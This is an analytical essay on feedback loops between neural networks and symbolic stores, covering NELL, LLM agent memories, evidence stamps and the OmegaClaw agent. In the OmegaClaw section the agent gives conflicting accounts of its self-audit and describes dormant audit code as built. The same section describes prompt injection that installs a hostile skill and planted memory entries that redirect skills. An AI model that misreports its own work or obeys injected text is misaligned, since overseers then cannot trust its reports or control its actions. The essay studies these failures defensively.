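The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program from Carnegie Mellon University, learned from its own conclusions. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010), Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues gave it 123 categories, such as cities, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four programs proposed new entries. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X", another read lists and tables on web pages, a third classified names by their words and spelling, and a fourth learned Horn rules from existing entries. NELL promoted the best-supported proposals to beliefs and retrained the programs on the enlarged store. None of the four was a neural network, but as in a neural-symbolic loop, their predictions became stored relations, which then became training data. Some newer loops that complete knowledge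 graphs also learn from their own conclusions.

NELL used *coupling constraints*, which linked what its programs learned so that success on one task limited mistakes on another. In 2010 these included type checks and mutually exclusive categories. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes three more in a later version. Programs that used different evidence about the same phrase should agree, every member of a category should also belong to the larger categories above it, and new beliefs should fit the learned Horn rules. NELL mostly penalized violations instead of forbidding them.

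Even with its early constraints, NELL's new beliefs became less accurate over its first 67 days:

| Rounds | New beliefs | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Each estimate comes from a random sample of 100 beliefs, so it could be off by up to about 10 points, but the decline is too large to be chance. Carlson and colleagues say it happened because NELL found the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to make more mistakes. The figures don't separate these causes, so they don't measure how much of the decline came from the loop itself.

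One of NELL's errors shows how the loop could contribute to mistakes. NELL correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From web pages about browsers, the phrase program then learned that "X are enabled in" indicates a baked good, and proposed "persistent cookies" as another. The spelling program also classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good because the phrase ends in "cookies". NELL counted this as support from two programs, although both relied on the same confusion between two meanings of "cookies".

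NELL's scoring made such mistakes more likely. The phrase program scored a proposal at 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of learned phrases that supported it. Four phrases gave a score of 0.94, which was enough to promote the proposal without support from any other program. The formula treated the phrases as independent evidence, even if NELL had learned all of them from the same false belief.

The decline was also uneven. The share of correct beliefs about card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to 0%, partly because of casino spam, while the share for cities fell from 92% to 80% and then rose to 96%. A falling average can therefore hide a few relations that have failed almost completely.

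### What human corrections did for NELL

People had little influence on NELL's first run. They spent a few minutes approving or rejecting each batch of rules it proposed. NELL never withdrew a belief once promoted. The later version could delete beliefs, and people could mark them as wrong on its website. During the first 802 rounds, they sent 85,088 corrections, or about 2.4 a month per category or relation.

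Mitchell and colleagues tested versions of NELL from 12 points between 2010 and 2016. They checked about 11,000 predictions by hand, leaving out any item that had received human feedback. Later versions made more accurate predictions, so the improvement wasn't limited to the items people had marked. But the team also gave NELL new learning tasks and programs during those years, and didn't run a version without corrections for comparison. The corrections probably helped, but the study doesn't show by how much.

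Some errors survived anyway. NELL had a strong belief that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", are positions in a sports team.

### Errors in the memories of language-model agents

Many language-model agents now keep records of past tasks and use them as examples for new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested different rules for adding and deleting these records. It used three agents, one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. The table gives their success rates in percent, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

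| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| the same, with deletion of unhelpful records | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| tasks that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| the same, with deletion of unhelpful records | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

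The agents did worse when they stored a record of every task than when they stored no new records. They tended to copy a record's output when its task resembled the current one, so they copied mistakes as well as successes. To check this, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the correct path substituted into each record it retrieved. The gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent stored every task, and nearly closed when it stored only good records.

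Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results helped all three agents when results were judged against correct answers. When a language model was the judge, deletion made two of the agents worse, because the judge sometimes discarded useful records. The results with correct answers are a best case, since a working loop rarely has correct answers to compare with. These memories contain examples instead of typed relations, so a loop with a symbolic engine might be affected more or less.

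Summarising records can introduce errors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, so the solutions themselves weren't the problem. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a false claim survives because each new version of a memory carries it over from the previous one.

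Stronger agents with full control of their memories also declined:

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best of several noisy results is usually higher than a later one, so chance may explain part of these declines. Comparing each model with its own results without a memory avoids this problem. By step 400, only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better than it had without a memory.

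Deleting a faulty lesson from an agent's memory may not remove its effects. If the agent followed the lesson on ten tasks and recorded what it did, it can infer the lesson again from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. Their remedy is to keep the records, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterward. Across nine combinations of models and tasks, this gave an average success rate of 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for using the records alone and 49.0% for storing only the lessons. In a more direct test, they kept the method the same but stored the guidance for later use, and success fell in all four settings, by between 3 and 28 points. This supports discarding the guidance, but the only evidence that errors reproduced is a correlation between earlier and later lessons.

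A symbolic engine has an advantage over many turns because applying a rule doesn't change its premises. If the store keeps source statements separate from derived ones, a program can delete all the derived statements and compute them again. The advantage disappears if the network is allowed to rewrite the source statements or replace several of them with a summary.

### Planted entries

Someone can also deliberately put a false statement where the network will read it. The admission gate may accept the statement because its types are correct and the source does contain it. Xiong and colleagues provide the closest evidence of how quickly this could do harm. They added noise to the driving agent's starting examples, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new. Deliberate errors could do more damage than random noise because an attacker can choose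 them for their effects.

A builder can limit how much support any one source provides and require a second, independent source for premises that many conclusions depend on. If a source later proves unreliable, the store's provenance records should make it possible to withdraw everything that came from it.

### Evidence stamps

NARS, the reasoning system behind NAL, uses provenance to prevent double counting. It gives each piece of input evidence an ID, and every statement carries the IDs of the evidence it rests on. *PCRLLM* (2025) calls this set the statement's *evidential base*, and NARS programs keep it in a record called a stamp. In the family story, the stamps would work like this:

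1. The network reads parent(Ann, Bob) from sentence 1 and parent(Bob, Cid) from sentence 2, so their stamps are {1} and {2}.
2. The engine derives grandparent(Ann, Cid) and gives it the stamp {1, 2}.
3. The network reads this result together with sentence 4, "That evening Ann read to her grandson", and writes grandparent(Ann, Cid) again. The write path gives the new entry the stamp {1, 2, 4}.
4. The engine compares the two stamps, finds that they share 1 and 2, and refuses to combine the entries into a more confident one.

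According to Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, the rule that combines judgments and raises their confidence is meant for distinct bodies of evidence. Docs.rs' *narust-158 0.3.1*, a Rust implementation of NARS, enforces this by returning no merged stamp when two stamps overlap.

The check can reject useful evidence. Sentence 4 adds the new information that Ann has a grandson, but the engine discards it because the rest of the stamp overlaps. *PCRLLM* explains that NARS doesn't track how much each piece of evidence contributed, so it can't add only the new part.

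The check can also miss reused evidence. In step 3, the write path has to record that the network's input included the engine's result. If it records only sentence 4, the stamps don't overlap and the engine combines the two entries. The Rust code also sets a maximum length for stamps, so a long derivation may lose some of its IDs. Two IDs don't guarantee two independent sources either, since two neighbours may be repeating the same rumour.

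A better formula is enough to handle some kinds of reuse. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) covers cases such as a neighbour passing on two reports about Ann. Subjective logic is a system for reasoning with uncertain opinions. In its standard form, discounting each report for the neighbour's reliability and then combining them counts the evidence about the neighbour twice. The paper proposes scaling down the evidence in each report instead, which gives the same result as combining the reports first and discounting them once. The two reports must still be independent of each other.

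### Withdrawing a false premise

Stamps can stop evidence from counting twice, but the loop also has to remove conclusions when their evidence turns out to be wrong. *Truth maintenance* does this by recording the reasons for each conclusion and revising the conclusion when those reasons fail. The idea dates from the 1970s, and Shapiro (1998) treats the term as essentially equivalent to "belief revision". CPUNeSy uses truth maintenance to remove cached conclusions that depended on a withdrawn source statement.

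Suppose the store holds parent(Ann, Bob), parent(Bob, Cid) and parent(Bob, Eve), and the engine has derived that Ann has a grandchild. If someone retracts parent(Bob, Cid), the engine should remove grandparent(Ann, Cid) but keep the conclusion that Ann has a grandchild, because Eve is still her grandchild. If someone also retracts parent(Ann, Bob), the engine should remove that conclusion too.

Circular support can keep a conclusion in the store after someone retracts a statement it depends on. Suppose the network has restated grandparent(Ann, Cid), and the store lists the original and the restatement as reasons for each other. If someone then retracts parent(Ann, Bob), each still appears to have a reason, so a program that deletes only statements with no remaining reasons would keep both. The engine can avoid this by recomputing the closure from the remaining source statements, or by requiring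 every chain of reasons to end at one of them.

The retraction also has to reach the network. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out that a symbolic program removes the withdrawn premise and recomputes, while a language model in a continuing conversation still has the old premise and its own earlier answer in its input. Telling the model to ignore them may not be enough, so the safest approach is to start again with an input that contains neither. If the network has trained on the false conclusion, neither the retraction nor a new input will remove its effect on the weights.

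*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language. If an agent learns that a hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the old record of its availability as superseded, marks any claim based on that record for checking, and keeps past decisions only as history. On 300 test questions, PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without passing changes along the chain of dependent memories, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, so the model usually had the new evidence anyway.

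The researchers also supplied the links between memories by hand. An engine in the loop can record these links itself whenever it applies a rule, which is a clear advantage of typed relations over text. It can't record a dependency that existed only in the network's reading, such as three entries that relied on the network's guess about who "Bob" was.

PACMI's tests also show why a store should mark old entries instead of overwriting them. A method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. But the store shouldn't mark an entry as outdated just because a new one concerns the same subject. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination can. TRACE therefore treats such conflicts as possible until a separate check confirms them.

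### After the network is retrained

Retraining can make entries stale even when the world hasn't changed. An old version of the network may have confused aunts with mothers, and a correction that lowered its scores of 0.95 to 0.80 may not suit the new version. Each entry should therefore record the version that produced it. When a new version arrives, the builder can let the old entries expire and have the new network reread their sources, starting with the premises that support the most conclusions. Carlson and colleagues similarly intended NELL to reread the previous day's text more accurately.

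Rereading every source may take too much computation. The builder can instead reread a random sample and let a relation's old entries expire only if the old and new networks often disagree about that relation. But agreement is weak evidence if the new network trained on the old entries, because it may have learned to repeat them. The builder should therefore keep some sources out of training and use them for this comparison.

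### Fresh evidence from outside

None of these remedies can reveal an error that is consistent with everything else in the store. The constraints in NELL, for example, can catch only conflicts, such as an entry labeled as both a city and an emotion. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a learning system can detect only whether it is consistent, and that it can become more consistent without becoming more correct.

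Agreement between programs can sometimes replace outside checks. If three or more programs make independent errors and are right more often than chance, their rates of agreement are enough to calculate each one's accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues report that a version of this method with weaker assumptions estimated accuracy to within 0.01 on average for 15 of NELL's categories. It still assumes errors are more likely to be independent than shared, so cases like "persistent cookies" could mislead it. In a two-way loop, where every part reads the same store, shared errors are likely to become more common over time.

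A builder therefore needs evidence from outside the loop, such as new documents, measurements or a person's judgment. This evidence should cover ordinary entries as well as those already flagged as doubtful. Otherwise, nobody will check the entries whose confidence double counting has inflated the most.

### What to log each turn

Most of these problems are hard to reconstruct afterwards unless the loop records the relevant information as it runs.

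| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| each new entry's source sentence and network version, and the derived facts in the network's input | evidence that the loop has already counted |
| the rule and premises behind each conclusion, and the number of steps back to a source | conclusions that depend on too many uncertain premises |
| every change in a score, with the evidence that caused it | scores that rise without new evidence |
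| entries admitted, held, rejected and withdrawn, for each relation | a single relation that has started to fail |
| the accuracy of a random sample of new entries | a decline that the store's overall accuracy hides |
| results on a fixed set of questions, with and without the store | a memory that has become worse than none |

The sample of new entries should be separate from any audit of the whole store. Of the beliefs NELL promoted over its first 67 days, 74% were correct, but only 57% of those from the last third were. A sample of 100 is large enough to detect a decline of that size, and a loop with many short turns can spread the sample over several turns. If accuracy falls, the builder can stop adding entries to the store while the engine continues to answer questions from the older ones.

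## OmegaClaw: a language model with an AtomSpace memory

OmegaClaw is an agent from SingularityNET, the organisation behind Hyperon, and it runs in a continuous loop. A language model handles the conversation, the AtomSpace is part of the agent's memory, and two symbolic engines, one for NAL and one for PLN, can reason over stored statements. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first thing to come out of Hyperon that an average person can simply chat with.

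The project started from OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. Goertzel asked Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, whether they could make a much nicer version in MeTTa. Hammer's first attempt was about two hundred lines of MeTTa and about a dozen of TypeScript. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core* still describes the core as about 200 lines, although most of the surrounding code is Python. Several copies of the code are online, but the original is the OmegaClaw-Core repository in the ASI Alliance's GitHub account. Its docs folder contains an introduction, tutorials and a reference.

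### One message through the loop

*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide to the version for an April 2026 hackathon, suggests a first test. The user asks the agent to search the web for trends in quantum computing, summarise them and remember the result. With the guide's default settings, the message goes through the loop like this:

1. The program picks up the message from a chat channel and builds a prompt. The prompt includes a list of the agent's skills, up to 30,000 characters of recent history, and up to 50,000 characters of results from the last skills it used.
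2. The language model writes a skill call, such as (tavily-search "quantum computing trends").
3. The MeTTa interpreter finds the stored equation for that skill and runs the Python function it names. The function contacts a separate search agent, which usually takes 30 to 60 seconds.
4. Up to five results come back as text, with the first 200 characters of each page. They go into the next prompt, and the model can then save a summary to memory and send it to the user.
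5. The loop can run for 50 turns after a human message. It then goes idle and wakes every ten minutes for one more turn.

None of these steps uses a reasoning engine, so this is a plain tool call. The model can also call NAL or PLN as a skill, but it controls when the engine runs, which premises it receives and how its conclusion is used. OmegaClaw therefore works as a two-way loop only on some turns. The guide suggests asking "What do you know about PLN? How confident are you in that?" to engage the reasoning layer. A language model could produce a fluent answer without running an engine, so a user would have to check the logs to see whether one ran.

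OmegaClaw has three kinds of memory: working memory, long-term memory and the AtomSpace. The installation includes a library for ChromaDB, a vector database, and a memory query returns up to 20 items. Much of what the agent recalls is therefore probably text that resembles the current topic. A symbolic engine can't reason from that text until the language model turns it into typed relations.

If the agent wakes every ten minutes, it runs about 144 turns a day without a new message, and each turn is another chance for double counting.

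### Module Spaces and Context Frames

The language model makes every decision, a weakness that Goertzel wants to remove. In February 2026 he proposed HyperClaw, a layer that would coordinate many kinds of AI program. It would sit on top of MeTTaClaw, Hammer's small MeTTa agent. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a summary of Goertzel's video about the proposal, lists three parts.

A *Module Space* gives every program the same interface, whether the program is a language model, a logic engine or a neural network. It extends the Neural Space, which did this for neural networks. A *Context Frame* is a typed record of the current state of a task. A set of MeTTa rules determines which modules get attention, with fast rules for carrying out a task and slow ones for steering the overall strategy.

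Goertzel's August 2026 post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, describes a frame as holding the task's goals, hypotheses, plans, evidence, budget and conditions for finishing. This keeps the authoritative record of the task outside any one model's input. If the task is to find Cid's maternal grandparents, the frame could record that the store has no mother for Cid and that two searches have already failed. A different language model could then take over without repeating those searches. Graph of States used a similar external record to keep a diagnosis on track.

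A new module can run beside the one it might replace, which Goertzel calls shadow mode, and take control only after it has been measured. This would make it fairly easy to test whether PLN improves OmegaClaw's answers. The first version of HyperClaw was meant for research tasks that use several language models, for example in finance. PLN and other Hyperon methods would work together over a shared AtomSpace only in the second version. The hackathon guide describes skills and doesn't mention Module Spaces or Context Frames.

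### Seven beliefs about itself

Max Botnick, the first agent SingularityNET built on OmegaClaw, works on the organisation's internal chat server. When Hammer asked it to audit its beliefs about itself, it stored seven in memory. A colleague named Kevin then challenged them.

The agent later gave Goertzel two accounts of the outcome. In one message it wrote that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only the outside challenge had exposed this. In another it wrote that its own audit had caught none and Kevin had caught two. In both accounts, the self-audit failed. Perhaps Kevin caught two and somebody found three more afterwards, but the agent doesn't mention this in either message. Goertzel relays the agent's figures without listing the seven beliefs or explaining what counted as inflated. Because the audit showed that the agent's self-knowledge was unreliable, the agent's account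 of the audit needs outside confirmation as much as the beliefs did.

In one of these messages, the agent expressed another false belief, that it could not open Google Drive links. After Goertzel objected that a link is just a web address, it tried again and read the file. This time the agent had underestimated its abilities, and a person again caught the mistake.

The file was a paper on when honesty pays for a self-modifying AI, which Goertzel had produced in an hour or two with GPT-5.5-Pro and other language models. The agent objected that one of its theorems assumed an agent can detect its own dishonesty. Goertzel agreed and added a new theorem, which limits the dishonesty H that remains across the whole system:

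H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)

Here θ is the share of hidden defects that audits expose, ζ is the noise in the audits, λ is the penalty for dishonesty, K is the overhead of auditing, and B reflects the burden of honest repair. Goertzel's post doesn't define ε, which is presumably a small allowance for imperfect decisions. If θ is 0, the denominator can't be positive, so the theorem gives no limit, however large the penalty.

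A large penalty isn't enough even when audits find something. Because λ also multiplies the noise, the limit can't fall below 2ζ/θ, which is 0.35 when ζ is 0.05 and θ is 0.286. Halving the noise, ζ, would lower this minimum as much as doubling θ, the share of defects that the audits expose.

The agent estimated θ at 0.286 by dividing the two beliefs caught by all seven beliefs. But θ is the share of defects caught, so if five beliefs were inflated, the estimate should be two out of five, or 0.4. Neither estimate is reliable with so few beliefs.

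### Why the store can't check itself

Suppose an agent stores the belief "I check sources before I answer". To audit it, the agent searches its memory and finds summaries such as "checked the source and replied". If the language model wrote those summaries without checking anything, they match the belief even though both are false. A symbolic reasoning engine can't detect the error, because it would derive its conclusions from the same summaries.

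The agent attributed the inflated beliefs to *compartmentalisation*. Each belief fitted the memories from its own context, and the audit didn't compare it with the contrary evidence in other contexts. Double counting could have had the same effect.

Max already had a scheduled check that compared remembered text with the episode it came from. According to the agent, this check didn't compare beliefs across contexts. It would catch a summary that had changed over time but miss an exaggeration that had been copied accurately.

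As a remedy, the agent proposed forcing comparisons across contexts on a schedule. A schedule helps because an agent that notices no contradiction has no reason to start an audit. Goertzel also worked out a version with repeated rounds. If each round exposed and repaired 20% of the remaining defects, about 11% would be left after ten rounds, provided the audits made no new mistakes.

Even when audits are scheduled, the same language model comparing the same summaries can find contradictions between them and still miss a falsehood they all share. An outside audit adds evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the chat server's logs, the record of which programs ran, or a person's memory of the conversation. To test the claim "I check sources before I answer", an auditor could pick 50 past answers at random and count how many followed a search. The auditor should also keep the schedule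 somewhere the agent can't edit.

Some days later, Goertzel asked whether the agent could add such audits to its own code. The agent replied that it had already built most of the parts, including a gate that admits, quarantines or rejects beliefs. Another part measures the overlap between two beliefs' sources by dividing the number they share by the number of distinct sources across both. The two grandparent entries, with stamps {1, 2} and {1, 2, 4}, have an overlap of 2/3. This measure is less strict than NARS's all-or-nothing rule and could leave room to use the new information in sentence 4.

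None of this was running in the agent's loop. The agent called the scheduling system "validated but dormant" and asked whether Goertzel wanted it switched on, though Goertzel claims in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", and the post describes the audit parts as already running in the agent's mind. Goertzel also sees the exchange as evidence that the agent can connect abstract mathematics to its own workings. It did find a real gap in the theorem. But some of the components it matched to the paper's terms weren't running, and a language model can produce a convincing match whether or not the components run.

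### Stored entries that run as code

A false belief about the agent can mislead it, but some entries in its AtomSpace can do more direct damage. OmegaClaw's skills are stored equations. The search skill from the earlier example looks like this:

```
(= (tavily-search $query)
   (py-call (agentverse.tavily_search $query)))
```

Settings have the same form. At startup, the program adds an entry such as (= (maxNewInputLoops) 50), which limits the agent to 50 turns after a message. If something added a second entry with the value 5,000, evaluating the setting could return both numbers, just as a bad entry made both Ann and Max grandparents of Cid. A second entry for tavily-search could send every query to another program.

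Goertzel intended this flexibility, and an agent that improves its own code needs some form of it. ASI Alliance warns that OmegaClaw may execute shell commands, delete files and change its own skills, memory and operational logic while running. It also warns of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a web page could contain an instruction to install a "corrected" search skill. If the model complied, the new equation could run on every later search.

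Truth maintenance helps much less with harmful skills than with false facts. Retracting a harmful equation stops it from running again, but doesn't restore a file it deleted or recall a message it sent. Type checks don't help much either, because a harmful skill can have the same types as a useful one.

A builder can reduce the risk by letting the network write only facts and storing them separately from the program. Even then, the interpreter may evaluate whatever a search returns, so a shell command inside a "fact" could run when a query finds that fact. The admission gate should also reject entries that contain the names of skills, or mark them as text that the interpreter must not evaluate. However, with these restrictions the agent could no longer improve its own skills without someone's approval.

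Other protections work outside the store. ASI Alliance advises users to run OmegaClaw in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible. The hackathon guide warns that anyone who joins an unattended chat channel gets full access to the agent and whatever it can do on the machine. ASI Alliance's instructions have the owner log in with a secret, which protects against strangers in the channel but not against instructions hidden on a web page. HyperClaw would also give each module only the permissions it needs.

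In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel argues that a gate on deliberate changes can't protect an agent's goals by itself, because forgetting, data corruption and quiet tampering bypass it. Goertzel proposes storing each important goal with the memories that support it and rules that rebuild the goal if its statement disappears. The gate is still needed alongside repair, because a single approved change could be too large to recover from.

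With both in place, the outcome depends on whether repair keeps up with the damage. If each round of changes adds 2 units of damage and repair then halves the total, the damage never exceeds 4 units. If repair removes only 1 unit per round, the damage grows without limit, even though no single round looks serious.

Repair could also preserve mistakes. If an attacker plants a goal along with memories that support it, the rules may rebuild the goal after its statement is deleted. Language-model agents can already relearn a deleted lesson from their records in much the same way. Goertzel proposes to measure recovery by deleting parts of a copied agent's memory and timing how long its goals take to return, but had not yet run the experiments. These experiments should test false goals as well as good ones.

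### What is missing, and how the team plans to test it

Goertzel says that Max is far from human-level intelligence and that its symbolic layer is thin. The agent has no sophisticated mechanism like ECAN for controlling which inferences it makes. It also can't create new concepts the way Goertzel intends Hyperon to.

The third missing part is a set of trained layers that would connect the language model's internal activations to structures in the AtomSpace. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) had already suggested creating Atoms that represent patterns of activation inside a language model and using logical reasoning to guide the model's retraining. OmegaClaw instead passes everything to its language model as text. Its default models run on other companies' servers, which don't give customers access to activations, so adding the trained layers would probably require a model with open weights.

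In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes adding such mechanisms one at a time. A group of OmegaClaw agents would implement each mechanism, compare the new version with the old one under matched conditions, and then keep, set aside or reject the change. The team had no set of tests for this comparison. Goertzel tried to think of a few simple ones but couldn't, so he put together a large collection with the help of language models.

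The proposed suite has ten parts, including a maze, a software project, a mathematics environment with a proof checker, and a simulated society. Some trials would test whether a new mechanism immediately improves decisions. Others would start different versions from the same saved state, give them the same experiences, and measure what each learns and forgets. The agent would also predict the cost and outcome of important actions before taking them. Comparing these predictions with what happened would test the agent's self-knowledge much better than asking it to list seven beliefs about itself.

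The suite would separate the effects of several mechanisms using *factorial comparisons*, which test every combination. Suppose an agent scores 40% with neither of two mechanisms, 45% with only a new reasoning method, 42% with only a new attention method, and 55% with both. The separate gains add up to 7 points and the combined gain is 15, so 8 points come from the interaction. The case for cognitive synergy has lacked this kind of measurement.

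Testing every combination of three mechanisms takes eight versions of the system, but testing every combination of 20 would take more than a million. Goertzel suspects that 20 mechanisms might produce a large jump that no 19 of them would. Checking that claim would take only 21 versions, the full system and 20 that each leave out one mechanism, but somebody would first have to build all 20 mechanisms.

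Agents would build many of the tests, which could bring back the problem with the self-audit. If the agents that write a test share a blind spot with the agents that take it, a high score won't reveal it. As safeguards, the plan would have specialised programs attempt each task first to show whether it is too easy or has a shortcut. It would also run deliberately bad agents to check that the scoring penalises them, and keep some test problems hidden until the candidate's code is final.

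Goertzel also lists results that should not count as progress, such as a single impressive demonstration or a module that is very active but has no measurable effect. By that standard, the conversations with Max don't yet show that the AtomSpace or the reasoning engines improve OmegaClaw. In August 2026 the team was trying out preliminary versions of the development loop, and it doesn't appear to have published any results from the suite since.

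## Testing whether the loop improves prediction

Research on knowledge graphs has come closer than the work on OmegaClaw to measuring what a loop adds, because its loops are simpler and each prediction has a known right answer. But most published comparisons in this research still leave out the versions of the system needed to tell whether the return path helped.

### Five versions of one system

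Suppose a loop predicts missing family relations better than the network inside it does on its own. The rules may have supplied information that the network lacked, or the extra rounds may have given the network more training. Neither would show that the engine's results had to go back to the network. To find out, a researcher can run five versions on the same test questions:

| Version | What it does | What it shows if the full loop scores higher |
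|---|---|---|
| Network alone | learns from the original data | something in the added parts helped |
| Engine alone | applies the rules to the original data | the network contributed |
| Network with extra compute | gets as much computing time as the loop | the gain wasn't just more computation |
| One-way pipeline | the network writes, the engine derives, and nothing returns | returning the results helped |
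| Full loop | repeats writing, deriving and returning | |

Suppose the network scores 0.40, the engine 0.33, the network with extra compute 0.43, the pipeline 0.47 and the loop 0.48. The loop beats the network by 0.08, but the pipeline already beats it by 0.07. The return path adds the remaining 0.01, which could be due to chance.

A second way to cut the loop is to have the engine compute the closure of the original data and then train the network on that closure once. This keeps the return path from the engine to the network, but the network never writes to the store. If the full loop does no better than this version, neither the network's guesses nor repeating the process helped the engine.

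A version labelled "network-only" may still have learned from the rules during training. *RulE* (2022) reports separate results for predictions from the network, from the rules and from a weighted sum of both, but it trains the network jointly with the rules. Its network-only results therefore don't show how well the network would predict if trained without the rules.

### One round on a knowledge graph

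A knowledge graph stores typed relations between two items, such as directed-by(Metropolis, Fritz Lang). The completion task hides one item of a relation, and the system ranks every item in the graph as a possible answer. The usual network for this task learns an *embedding* (a list of numbers) for each item and relation, and combines them to score any proposed relation.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *UniKER*, built a loop around such networks. Suppose a rule derives that Ann is Dee's great-grandparent from three parent relations, and the graph is missing the middle one, parent(Bob, Cid). One round goes like this:

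1. The engine applies its rules to the current graph and adds the conclusions. The great-grandparent rule can't fire yet.
2. The network trains on the enlarged graph.
3. The network scores the relations in the graph, and the program deletes those with the lowest scores.
4. The program looks for rules that lack a single premise and has the network score that premise. If parent(Bob, Cid) scores above a threshold, it enters the graph, and the engine can derive the great-grandparent relation in the next round.

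Step 4 saves a lot of work, because the network doesn't have to score every possible pair of people.

Two earlier loops return the engine's results differently. IterE, from *Iteratively Learning Embeddings and Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2019), also uses the network to score the rules. The network represents each relation as a matrix and multiplies two matrices to follow two relations in a row. If the matrix for "parent" times itself is close to the matrix for "grandparent", the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent gets a high score. The engine applies the high-scoring rules, and the network trains on the conclusions, each labeled with the score of the rule that produced it. The new matrices then change the rules' scores.

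RUGE, from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules*, keeps the rules fixed and adjusts the network's training targets. One of its rules derives who directed a film from a list of each director's films, with a confidence of 0.99. Suppose the network gives the premise a score of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.6. With the setting that worked best in their tests, the new target for the conclusion is

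0.6 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.609

The change is tiny, but RUGE repeats it throughout training.

### What the early loops gained

Researchers usually score this task by *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3, or 0.53. The table compares each loop with the same kind of network alone. The tests on IterE's "sparse" graphs include only relations that involve at least one rarely mentioned item.

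| Loop | Graph | Test relations | Network alone | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUGE | FB15K | 59,071 | 0.690 | 0.768 |
| RUGE | YAGO37 | 50,000 | 0.417 | 0.431 |
| IterE | WN18-sparse | 3,590 | 0.913 | 0.901 |
| IterE | FB15k-sparse | 22,013 | 0.620 | 0.613 |
| UniKER | FB15k-237 | 20,466 | 0.334 | 0.539 |
| UniKER | WN18RR | 3,134 | 0.469 | 0.492 |

The UniKER figures are for RotatE, the strongest network that Cheng and colleagues used in the loop. On Family, a graph of kinship relations, UniKER raised RotatE's score from 0.862 to 0.924.

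pLogicNet, which Qu and Tang presented in 2019, links a network to weighted rules and trains the two to agree on which missing relations are true. When Cheng and colleagues tested it, it scored 0.768 on Family, 0.364 on FB15k-237 and 0.340 on WN18RR. RotatE alone did better on Family and WN18RR. It also beat RUGE on all three graphs.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments still help separate the possible causes of a gain. Extra computation is unlikely to explain RUGE's improvement on FB15K. Each training pass took only 24% longer than the network's, and Guo and colleagues tuned both systems the same way and stopped training when validation scores stopped improving.

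"Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules" attributes RUGE's success partly to its repeated exchange between rules and network, because RUGE beat KALE, which injects the rules only once. But KALE extends TransE, a much weaker network than ComplEx, which RUGE extends. On FB15K, KALE scored 0.123 above TransE, while RUGE scored 0.078 above ComplEx. On YAGO37, the gains were 0.018 for KALE and 0.014 for RUGE. KALE's larger gains don't show that a single injection is better, since a weak network is easier to improve, but with different underlying networks, the comparison can't show that repetition is better either.

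### Does each new round help?

IterE's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on a sparse version of FB15k-237 rose over successive rounds. But each round also gave the network ten more passes over its data, which would improve an ordinary network too. Comparing IterE with an ordinary network given the same extra compute would separate the effect of the loop from that of longer training.

UniKER's score on Family rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and Cheng and colleagues usually stopped after two to four rounds. UniKER applies its rules only once per round, so it needs several rounds to derive conclusions that depend on other conclusions. In a separate test on six datasets, the engine found most of the correct conclusions within four rounds without any network. The early gains could therefore come largely from the engine deriving these conclusions rather than from its exchange with the network.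 Computing all the conclusions the rules can derive and then training the network on them once would test this.

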